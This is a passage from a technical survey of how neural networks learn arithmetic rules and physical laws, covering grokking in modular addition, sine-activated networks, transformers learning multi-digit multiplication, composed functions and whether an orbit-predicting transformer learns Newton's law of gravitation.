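He and colleagues describe the transition differently. They trained their network for p = 23 on 75 per cent of the pairs, with strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Test accuracy reached about 70 per cent while the network was still memorising, because the network gives the same output for a + b and b + a. It therefore answered a test pair correctly if the training set contained the same pair in reverse order, and it failed on all the other test pairs.

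By the end of this stage, after about 2,200 steps, each neuron had a dominant frequency mixed with noise from other frequencies, which He and colleagues call a perturbed Fourier solution. From then on, reducing the training loss further strengthened the dominant frequencies while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, the training loss was so small that weight decay acted almost alone, and the remaining errors disappeared slowly. In this account, the memorising network already contains a noisy version of the rule, and later training removes the noise.

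Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move between two separate basins, which are regions of weight space where the training loss is near zero. The hidden features are almost frozen in the memorising basin and structured in the generalising one. Cullen and colleagues compare basins using the local learning coefficient λ. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights work almost equally well.

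Suppose a loss depends on two weights. If it is w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If it is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. A Bayesian learner with enough data assigns more probability to the basin with the smaller λ if both fit equally well. This argument resembles the volume hypothesis and has a similar gap, since gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. Cullen and colleagues do not derive when, or whether, training moves from one basin to the other.

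Cullen and colleagues estimated λ during training for p = 53 and a network of 1,024 neurons that square their summed inputs, using only the training data. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed. This measured fall is the best evidence for their account, because their formulas do not predict it. For a network of this size, the formulas give a λ of at most 27,136 for the memorising basin and 80,896 for the generalising basin. They describe the second figure as a reference value and note that λ is lower if the trained network has fewer effectively distinct neurons. λ would drop below 27,136 only if there were fewer than about 344 such neurons. The estimates also changed by orders of magnitude with the settings of the sampling method, so they can be meaningfully compared only when the settings are the same.

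The two accounts differ on whether the waves exist before the jump. The waves are already present in the memorising network according to He and colleagues, but Gromov reports that no periodic structure has formed when the network first fits its training data. Gromov's finding agrees better with Cullen and colleagues and with the nearly constant kernel that Mohamadi and colleagues measured. Gromov's networks also learned the rule without weight decay, so using weight decay to remove noise cannot be the only way to learn it.

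Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), however, found in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that features changed continuously throughout training in one-layer transformers with p = 113. They conclude that describing training as a switch from fixed to learned features is too simple. Mohamadi and colleagues had seen almost no early change in a one-layer transformer, but they used plain gradient descent, whereas Singh and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser. The choice of optimiser may explain part of the difference, although Gromov saw the same general pattern with both types.

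Singh and colleagues also showed that a small change to the architecture can shorten the delay. Normalising the vectors that enter the feed-forward network shortened it the most. Without this step, the transformer relied heavily on the vectors' length while memorising. All the variants they compared eventually learned periodic features, so the normalisation changed the speed of learning far more than it changed the final rule.

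### Replacing the ReLU with a sine

If the rule consists of waves, a network whose neurons output waves should represent it more easily. Huang and Li (2025) tested this in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* by changing only the activation function. They used a network with one hidden layer to add m numbers modulo p. The input lists how many times each number occurs, so their order does not matter.

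Two sine neurons are enough to compute sums of any length modulo p. Both give the number r a weight of r·360°/p, so each adds up the angles of all the inputs. The first neuron outputs the sine of the total, and the second adds a constant of 90° and therefore outputs the cosine. The output weights for each answer q are the sine and cosine of q's angle, so its score is the cosine of the difference between the total and q's angle, which equals 1 only for the right answer.

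For example, when p = 12, the angles for 5, 9 and 4 add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, so the two neurons output 0 and −1. The score for q is then −cos(30°q), which is highest at q = 6, the remainder when 18 is divided by 12. The calculation is the same however many numbers are added.

Without constants, two sine neurons still work at any one length m, because adding 90°/m to every weight shifts the total by 90°. Huang and Li give a network without constants that works for all lengths at once, using about p/2 neurons, except that when p is odd it fails if the answer is 0. The two-neuron network with constants is exact, but its scores are close together. For p = 97, the right answer scores only 0.002 higher than its neighbours.

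A ReLU network needs a width d of at least

(m − p) / (p + 2)

to be right on every sum of m numbers. To see why, start with m zeros and change them to ones, one at a time. The right answer goes up by one at each step and returns to zero after p − 1. Along this path, each ReLU neuron can bend the graphs of the scores only once. Between bends, the difference between two scores is a straight line, which can change sign only once. A network with few neurons therefore cannot switch answers often enough.

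The bound is 12 neurons for p = 2 and m = 50, which is the full parity of 50 bits, and 10 neurons for p = 97 and m = 1,000. It is negative when m is smaller than p, so it rules out nothing for short sums.

A ReLU network without constants also cannot be exact at both of two lengths that leave different remainders modulo p, whatever its width. For example, with p = 97, an input of four ones is 4/3 times an input of three ones. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies all its scores by the same number, so the network gives both inputs the same top answer, but the right answers are 3 and 4. Constants would remove this obstacle, but the argument about bends still applies with them, so no ReLU network of fixed width is exact at every length.

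### Capacity and sample size

Huang and Li prove that, for sums of a fixed length, a network of width d needs about dp examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A sine network of constant width therefore needs about p examples, and the guarantee covers any such network that fits the training data. The table compares this result with earlier ones for sums of two numbers.

| Learner | Examples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | Leading term for p = 97 |
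|---|---|---|
| Kernel method (Mohamadi and colleagues) | at least a fixed fraction of p² | an unknown fraction of 9,409 |
| Large-margin network (Mohamadi and colleagues) | at most p^(5/3) | 2,048 |
| Sine network of constant width (Huang and Li) | at most p | 97 |

Usual training methods cannot learn modular addition from many fewer than p examples, because they treat the p answers alike at the start. With p = 97, about 35 answers have not yet appeared as labels after 97 random examples, and the learner cannot tell which of them belongs to which sum. For large p, Huang and Li use this argument to derive a lower bound on the number of examples that is also proportional to p.

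The upper bound of dp also holds for ReLU networks, so a sine network's advantage in this theorem comes from needing only a small d. The results do not prove that a ReLU network needs more data for short sums.

Greater expressive power would not be an advantage in itself. Huang and Li warn that sine networks can have infinite VC dimension when the inputs have no upper limit. They cite a class of functions that output the sign of sin(ax), where a is the only adjustable number. With a = 112.5°, the inputs 1, 2 and 4 give angles of 112.5°, 225° and 450°, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. Other values of a give the other seven patterns. Doubling the input in effect shifts to the next binary digit of a, so a learner free to choose any a, with as many digits as needed, could memorise random labels for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on with one weight.

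The guarantee for sine networks still holds because no count in a sum of m numbers can exceed m. This limits how many digits of a weight can affect the labels, so the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of m. Sine networks suit modular addition because they can represent it with very few neurons, and their capacity as a class stays small on the inputs that occur.

### Accuracy and longer sums

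Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks with the same widths, data and optimiser settings on sums of two, three and four numbers. The sine networks were consistently more accurate on new sums and needed fewer neurons to reach a given accuracy. The difference in accuracy grew as the networks became narrower, until optimisation began to fail. Two neurons can represent the target, but training may need more to find it. With plain stochastic gradient descent, sine networks still did better than ReLU networks, but they improved slowly and never became as accurate as with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser. A one-layer transformer also needed fewer examples when its feed-forward network used a sine.

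Networks of 1,024 neurons were trained on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers and tested on sums of up to 811. With enough training data (8,000 examples sufficed), sine networks made no errors at the training lengths and almost none at much greater ones. ReLU networks performed poorly even at the training lengths and did no better than guessing on long sums. These comparisons use the strength of weight decay that gave the best accuracy in each case, so they show both kinds of network at their best. A sine network with constants was less sensitive to the strength of weight decay and stayed accurate over a wider range of lengths.

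The sample-size guarantee does not cover this result, because it applies only to new sums of the same length as the training sums. Longer sums need more accurate weights. In the two-neuron network for p = 97, neighbouring answers are 3.7° apart. An error of 0.09° in the angle of one number does not change the answer when that number occurs 19 times, but over 811 occurrences it adds up to 73°, or about 20 answers. Many sets of weights therefore fit the short sums but fail on long ones. The sine networks succeeded because training led to weights more accurate than the short sums require.

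## Multiplying four-digit numbers

Each digit of an ordinary product is also the remainder when a sum is divided by 10. That sum consists of several smaller products and a carry, which a network has to compute from the digits of both numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. It had two layers, each with four attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). After 13 passes over 80,800 training examples, only about 1 per cent of its answers were completely right, and continuing to 60 passes did not help. A network with 12 layers of eight heads each did no better.

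The small architecture can represent the task, as far as a test can show, because it got all 1,000 test products right when trained by a different method. That method starts with written steps and gradually removes them, so the finished network also answers without them. The failed network got only about 1 per cent of its training examples right, so the search for weights had stalled rather than settled on a wrong function that fits the data.

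### What a middle digit depends on

Write the two numbers as a₃a₂a₁a₀ and b₃b₂b₁b₀, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, and the answer as c₇…c₀. Long multiplication works column by column. The partial products of column k are all the products aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k, and sₖ is their sum. Adding the carry from the previous column gives the running sum:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁.

The digit cₖ is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the new carry rₖ is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. The columns for 3,746 × 5,829 are as follows.

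| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6·9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 6·2 + 4·9 | 48 | 5 | 53 | 3 |
| 2 | 6·8 + 4·2 + 7·9 | 119 | 5 | 124 | 4 |
| 3 | 6·5 + 4·8 + 7·2 + 3·9 | 103 | 12 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 4·5 + 7·8 + 3·2 | 82 | 11 | 93 | 3 |
| 5 | 7·5 + 3·8 | 59 | 9 | 68 | 8 |
| 6 | 3·5 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

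Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 21,835,434. Ten partial products influence c₃, four in its own column and six through the carry. Together they involve all eight input digits. The units digits affect column 4 only through the carry. Changing the first number from 3,746 to 3,745 leaves the partial products of column 4 the same but lowers the carry from 11 to 10, which changes the digit from 3 to 2.

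The digits at the two ends are much easier. c₀ depends only on a₀ and b₀. The leading digits of a and b nearly determine c₇. If they are 3 and 5, the product lies between 15 and 24 million, so c₇ is 1 or 2.

### The order of learning

The networks of Bai and colleagues write the answer from the units digit upwards. The loss on c₀ and c₁ fell to almost zero within the first few training steps, followed by the loss on c₇. The network eventually learned c₂, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. By then the whole gradient came from the loss on these four digits, yet that loss stayed flat. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

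About 81 per cent of the individual digits were right, but only 1 per cent of the answers were completely right. If the errors had fallen independently on all eight digits, about 19 per cent of the answers would have been completely right. The actual share was lower because the errors fell on the same few digits.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) suggest why transformers learn some digits before others. They studied sums of four three-digit numbers and proved that a single input digit gives no information about any digit of the answer except the highest. A lower digit becomes partly predictable from one input digit only when the carry out of its column is known. Their transformers learned the digits from highest to lowest, even when they had to write the units digit first. When the researchers left the thousands digit out of the loss, accuracy on the three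 lower digits stayed at chance.

The same group trained networks to multiply a long number by a single digit, and the networks learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle digits last. Training seems to fit whatever simple correlations are in the data, and learning one digit can make another easier to learn. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the product are the furthest from having any simple correlation with the input.

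### Removing the written steps

The method that worked is called implicit chain of thought. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the version that Bai and colleagues used. The network first learns to write intermediate steps before the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360, from 12 × 4 and 12 × 30. The researchers then repeatedly delete a few symbols from the beginning of the steps and continue training, until only the question and the answer remain.

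Deng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 117 million weights, using 808,000 examples for each size of problem.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the network that no longer writes its steps is 11 times as fast as the one that does. The steps have to be removed gradually, because each deletion suddenly raises the loss. Deng and colleagues also reset the optimiser's running averages after each deletion, and occasionally removed more symbols than the schedule required to make the next stage less abrupt. Leaving out either measure made the results worse. With 11-digit numbers, the network still had to write some of the steps.

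Bai and colleagues removed eight symbols after each pass over the data, and their two-layer network reached 100 per cent after 13 passes. By the end of this schedule, the training examples look exactly like those of the failed network, but the weights come from a network that could already do most of the calculation without writing it down. This is good evidence that the search caused the earlier failure. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a similar schedule for parities needs only a polynomial number of examples.

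Training with written steps can still fail if the steps are badly designed. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained very small transformers with written steps. They learned addition and subtraction perfectly, but their accuracy on multiplication and division stayed at 8 per cent from 5,000 to 100,000 training steps.

### Inside the successful network

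Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each output digit changed. In the successful network, the input digits affected the same output digits as they do in long multiplication. In the failed network, several input digits that should affect the middle of the answer had little effect on it. They also estimated the running sum from each network's internal vectors with a linear formula, and the estimates were much more accurate for the successful network.

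The network's attention forms a small tree. In the first layer, each head attends from a position to one digit of each number, so the vector at that position holds information about a pair of digits. The second layer collects information about the required pairs from these positions. To predict c₂, for example, the network has to combine a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ with a carry that depends mostly on a₁b₀ and a₀b₁.

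1. While reading the input, the first layer stores the pair a₂, b₀ at the position of b₀. At the position of b₂, one head stores a₁ and b₁ and another stores a₀ and b₂.
2. At the position of c₀, the first layer stores the two pairs that determine most of the carry.
3. At the position where the network predicts c₂, the second layer attends to these earlier positions and gathers all five pairs.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of two digit vectors. Each pair of digits gives a different average, so later parts of the network can compute the digits' product from it. The successful network also represents digits with sine and cosine waves, much like networks that learn modular addition. The failed network shows no obvious pattern of this kind.

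If the network fails because it doesn't compute the running sum, training it to do so should fix the failure. Bai and colleagues tested this with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trains the network to predict something besides the answer. They attached a linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained each output to predict the running sum ĉₖ at the position where the network predicts cₖ. They then added a multiple of the squared error of these predictions to the usual loss. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy without training on written steps. It learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, as before, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. Its attention formed a similar tree, and one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

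The running sum is probably easier to learn than its last digit because it rises steadily with the digits in its column. In the example, raising a₁ from 4 to 5 adds 8 to s₃. The last digit changes erratically as the sum rises, so on average it has little relation to any single input digit. The auxiliary loss is a form of intermediate supervision, and it works only because the researchers know which intermediate quantity to train the model to predict. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

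### A local minimum or a long plateau

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum. Unlike Safran and Shamir, they did not show that training stops at a true minimum. Their loss curves are consistent with a local optimum but do not prove one, because a flat curve can also end in a sudden drop, as it does for sparse parities. They trained for only sixty passes over 80,800 examples, which may have been too few to reach such a drop.

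Other groups have trained transformers to answer four-digit products directly, with much better results in some cases. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) changed only the format. They trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million weights on a million examples. With no spaces between the digits, 1 per cent of its answers were right. With a space between neighbouring digits, three runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent. The network again learned the digits at the ends first and the two in the middle last, but this time it learned the middle digits too.

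Satariyan and colleagues suspect that the spaces help because the network predicts each digit from the position just before it. Without a space, that position holds the previous digit, so one vector has to both represent that digit and prepare the next. With a space, the vector only has to prepare the next digit. In the trained network, the vectors at these positions form a ring ordered by the size of the carry. They replaced the vector for column 3 before the last layer with one from another product that had a different carry but nearly always the same column sum. The predicted digit changed to match the new carry in 84 per cent of cases. Because the column sums matched, the vector may hold the running sum instead of the carry. Bai and colleagues had to supply the running sum through their auxiliary loss. The remaining errors were almost always off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would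 produce.

This comparison has weaknesses. The format without spaces had only one run, and spaces also give the network more positions to compute with. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested which of these effects matters.

Bai and colleagues also cite a two-billion-parameter model that they say still plateaus at 95 per cent after fine-tuning on the task. The figure comes from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023), which describes a family of models called MathGLM. Its arithmetic models were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned from a language model. They trained on 50 million arithmetic problems of many kinds, starting with numbers of up to five digits. The training data split long expressions into steps, but a single product is one operation, so the model answers it directly.

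| Network | Training examples | Four-digit products right |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers (Bai and colleagues) | 80,800 | about 1% |
| 12 layers (Bai and colleagues) | 80,800 | about 1% |
| GPT-2 Small (Deng and colleagues) | 808,000 | 29% |
| Six layers, no spaces (Satariyan and colleagues) | 1 million | 1% |
| Six layers, with spaces (Satariyan and colleagues) | 1 million | 89% |
| MathGLM, 10 million weights | 50 million, all operations | 79.7% |
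| MathGLM, 2 billion weights | 50 million, all operations | 94.9% |

A network that gets 95 per cent of whole answers right has learned the middle digits and makes occasional mistakes, whereas the small network that got 1 per cent right never learned those digits. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because the smallest MathGLM model, with 10 million weights, reached almost 80 per cent. It was trained on far more data and on a mixture of easy and hard problems, but the experiments in the table differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered.

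Together, these results suggest that transformers can learn multiplication from answers alone, and that whether training stalls depends on the data and the format. It is safer to say that Bai and colleagues observed a plateau than a local minimum, although the two-layer network may still have a true local minimum there even if larger networks do not.

### A grid instead of a line

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing the numbers in a line and asking for the answer in one pass. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. Wei therefore disputes the idea that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect one another.

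Wei's alternative is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of numbers that a small network updates repeatedly. The network computes each cell's new value using only that cell and its eight neighbours. The inputs are binary numbers, and the cell in row i and column j starts with aᵢ·bⱼ, the product of bit i of one input and bit j of the other. At every step, each number outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left, so all the partial products that belong to the same digit of the answer arrive in the same row of column 0. Meanwhile, each cell in column 0 keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row.

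For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, columns 0 and 1 both start as 1, 1, 0, 0, listed from the lowest bit. After one step, column 1 is empty and column 0 is 1, 2, 1, 0. The 2 then becomes a 0 and a carry, giving 1, 0, 2, 0, and the next step gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary.

The network that learned this rule has 321 weights. It trained for about 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. The largest problems took 4,106 steps.

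The result is impressive, but Wei gives the network much of the solution in advance:

- The starting grid contains all the partial products. In binary this is the whole of the multiplication, so only the addition and the carries remain.
- Each cell comes with a second number, cos(πv), where v is the cell's value. It is 1 if v is even and −1 if v is odd, which makes the remainder after division by 2 easy to compute.
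- Training supplies the correct next state of the grid for randomly chosen states along the way, so the network only ever has to learn a single step.
- After each step, the procedure rounds every cell to a whole number, which prevents small errors from accumulating.

The network therefore receives more intermediate supervision than the one that Bai and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss. In both studies, multiplication is easy to learn once training breaks it into steps. But the studies address different questions, because Wei's automaton takes more steps for longer numbers, whereas a transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers. Within those layers, it has to combine all eight input digits to find c₃, however the digits are arranged on the page.

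The network's architecture matters as well as the grid. Wei used the same grid and training for five other networks, including two transformers and Mamba, an architecture that reads its input in sequence. All five learned to predict single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they applied the rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, whose weights depend on the size of the grid. A convolution applies the same local rule everywhere, so its structure matches this task, just as the structure of sine neurons matches modular addition.

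### Functions composed of many steps

Multiplication is a calculation in which each step uses the result of the one before. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves general results about such calculations. Its task uses permutations, which are rules that rearrange the numbers from 1 to N. The network has to learn k hidden permutations, which stay fixed, while k others appear in the input and change every time. The network starts with a number, applies the first hidden permutation, then the first one in the input, and continues to alternate.

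Suppose k is 2 and the starting number is 1. The first hidden permutation might send 1 to 3, and the first input permutation might send 3 to 2. The second hidden permutation might then send 2 to 5, and the second input permutation might send 5 to 4, so the answer is 4. Wang and colleagues compare this to answering questions that combine facts in a prompt with facts in memory. If a prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, a reader can't tell when John plays without knowing that quarterbacks play football.

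A transformer can combine steps in parallel, so it needs fewer layers than steps. The first layer can compute a single round (one hidden and one input permutation) for every possible starting number and every place in the chain. The second layer joins neighbouring rounds into pairs, the third joins pairs into fours, and so on. When k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough for k rounds, so 16 rounds take five layers.

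Learning the function from its final answers is far harder. For N = 5 and k = 16, there are 120^16 possible sets of hidden permutations, and by the formula for finite classes, about 1,600 examples are enough to reach 95 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent probability. But Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm needs either a number of queries that grows as N to a power proportional to k, or query answers so precise that estimating them would take a similar number of examples. If the power were exactly k, that number would be about 150 billion.

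The reason is much the same as for parity. A learner that knows 15 of the 16 hidden permutations and guesses the last at random is right one time in five on average, which is no better than guessing the answer.

Starting with easier examples solves this problem. Wang and colleagues train first on single rounds, then on chains of two, four, eight and so on. In each stage, one layer learns to join the shorter chains that the previous layer has learned. About k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 16 rounds this is still a billion, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how many examples are needed in practice. But k⁴N⁶ grows far more slowly than 5^k. Going from 16 rounds to 32 multiplies k⁴N⁶ by 16 and 5^k by 150 billion.

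Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for training on all the lengths at once, so the examples do not have to come in order. Until an early layer has learned its part, the next layer receives only uniform averages and has almost no gradient, so the layers still learn one after another. In an experiment, an ordinary transformer learned chains of four rounds from 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four rounds, but it failed when trained only on chains of four. The proofs cover a simplified transformer with many of its weights fixed in advance.

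This may help explain the results on multiplication. Deng and colleagues' data for four-digit products contain no shorter numbers, and Bai and colleagues followed their setup. MathGLM's training included shorter numbers. But easy examples are not always enough. Satariyan and colleagues deliberately included many products with few carries, and their network without spaces still failed.

Some composed functions can also be learned without intermediate help. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a large fixed graph in which many separate paths lead out from one central node. The training data included every individual connection and some complete paths. Given the last node of a path it had never seen as a whole, the network had to list the path's nodes from the centre outwards. The networks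 succeeded, even though naming the first node seems to require tracing every connection back from the end. Their vectors for the nodes had come to reflect distances in the whole graph, which replaced many lookups with one comparison. Transformers had failed, even on small graphs, in an earlier version of the task that gave a different graph in each prompt.

### What current language models do

Language models used to be poor at multiplication without written steps. In tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 got 4 per cent of four-digit products right when it had to answer immediately and 77 per cent when it wrote out its steps. With five-digit numbers, the figures were 0 and 44 per cent.

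The best recent models multiply much larger numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. No model solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but in a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The published results do not separate immediate answers from answers after written reasoning, so they do not show that these models can multiply in a single pass. Some commercial models may also use tools, as Bai and colleagues point out, and a model that can run a calculator program only has to copy the numbers correctly.

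Written steps matter for other mathematics. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) erased the reasoning that open models of up to 32 billion parameters had written before answering problems from two competition sets. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual symbols lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything.

Further training can also teach a model to use steps it has already seen. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on multiplications, only 10 or 25 per cent of which included the steps. Their accuracy was close to zero when they gave their most likely output. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, then raised their accuracy to 100 per cent.

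Small current models still make mistakes that follow a pattern. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit is still correctly even or odd in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with 44.4 per cent for a random baseline. In the higher columns, more than 64 per cent of the errors are off by one, like those of the network that Satariyan and colleagues trained. Misreading the numbers is not the main problem, at least for models that also accept images and sound. The models in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) read more than 99 per cent of the numbers correctly in every form of input, even where their multiplication accuracy dropped substantially.

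## Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

A network can do its training task almost perfectly and still not learn the law behind the data. Astronomy has a famous example of this gap. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. This was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

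F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law explains tides and falling objects, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. Each training sequence lists the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The stars have 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. The simulation ignores the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse.

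The transformer had 109 million weights and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the symbols that a transformer reads and predicts). To turn positions into tokens, Vafa and colleagues divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

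### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law in the way the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. By the no-free-lunch theorem, such examples never settle the remaining answers, so the answers a learner gives reveal its inductive bias. The probe compares this bias with a proposed state, meaning the facts that determine everything that happens next. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, the relative positions and the relative velocities. In a board game, it is the arrangement of the pieces. The probe has four steps:

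1. Pick a random function that depends only on the state, and use it to label a small set of inputs.
2. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many random functions, starting from the original network each time, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Suppose inputs A and B lead to state 1, and inputs C and D lead to state 2. Each pair is like two orders of moves that produce the same board. A random function labels each state 0 or 1. The table shows what three learners might predict for A, B, C and D, in that order.

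| Labels of states 1 and 2 | Follows the state | Merges the states | Splits the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Same prediction within a state | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Different predictions across states | 50% | 0% | 25% |

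The last two rows show R-IB and D-IB. R-IB, the bias towards respecting state, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that two inputs in different states get different predictions. Even an ideal learner gets only 50 per cent on D-IB here, because the two states have the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1. Both are needed because a learner that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

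For orbits, the labels are numbers instead of zeros and ones. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the label is a random linear function of the state. For each pair of inputs, they measured the squared difference between the network's predictions, averaged across the datasets. They did the same for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The network's results were very different from the oracle's, as it often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

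Part of this failure may be unavoidable. The state includes each planet's mass, but a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass when the star is at least 500 times heavier and the planets do not affect one another. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave the network two labelled points from every test sequence, but the results were still poor.

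### Keeping enough of the board to list legal moves

The same probe gave mixed results on two simpler problems. In the lattice problem, a marker moves left or right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. In the other, the input is a list of moves in the board game Othello, and the state is the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and the networks' top predictions were nearly always legal.

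On the lattice, the scores were high for two positions and fell as the line grew longer. The transformer consistently did worse than the other networks, which process a sequence step by step. With five positions, its R-IB was 0.48, against 0.78 for an LSTM, a recurrent network. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. An identical transformer that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training to predict moves improved neither score.

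Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation in the training task. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to tell them apart. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. In the probe, the transformer was worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves (D-IB of 0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). On the lattice, all three moves are legal everywhere except at the two ends, and the networks were again worse at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves.

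Vafa and colleagues also trained the pretrained transformer to report which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights. Despite its low scores on the two measures, the pretrained network had clearly learned something useful about the board that they did not capture.

### Five formulas for one force

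To test more directly whether the orbit network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions at the remaining points were poor, often wrong in both direction and size.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, using data from 9,000 other systems and two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses are constant within a system, so the network could in principle infer their product from those two points and then only have to work out the effect of distance. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the network's predictions.

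| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

An oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar training states did much better. The same search recovered m₁m₂/r² from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that already had the right state.

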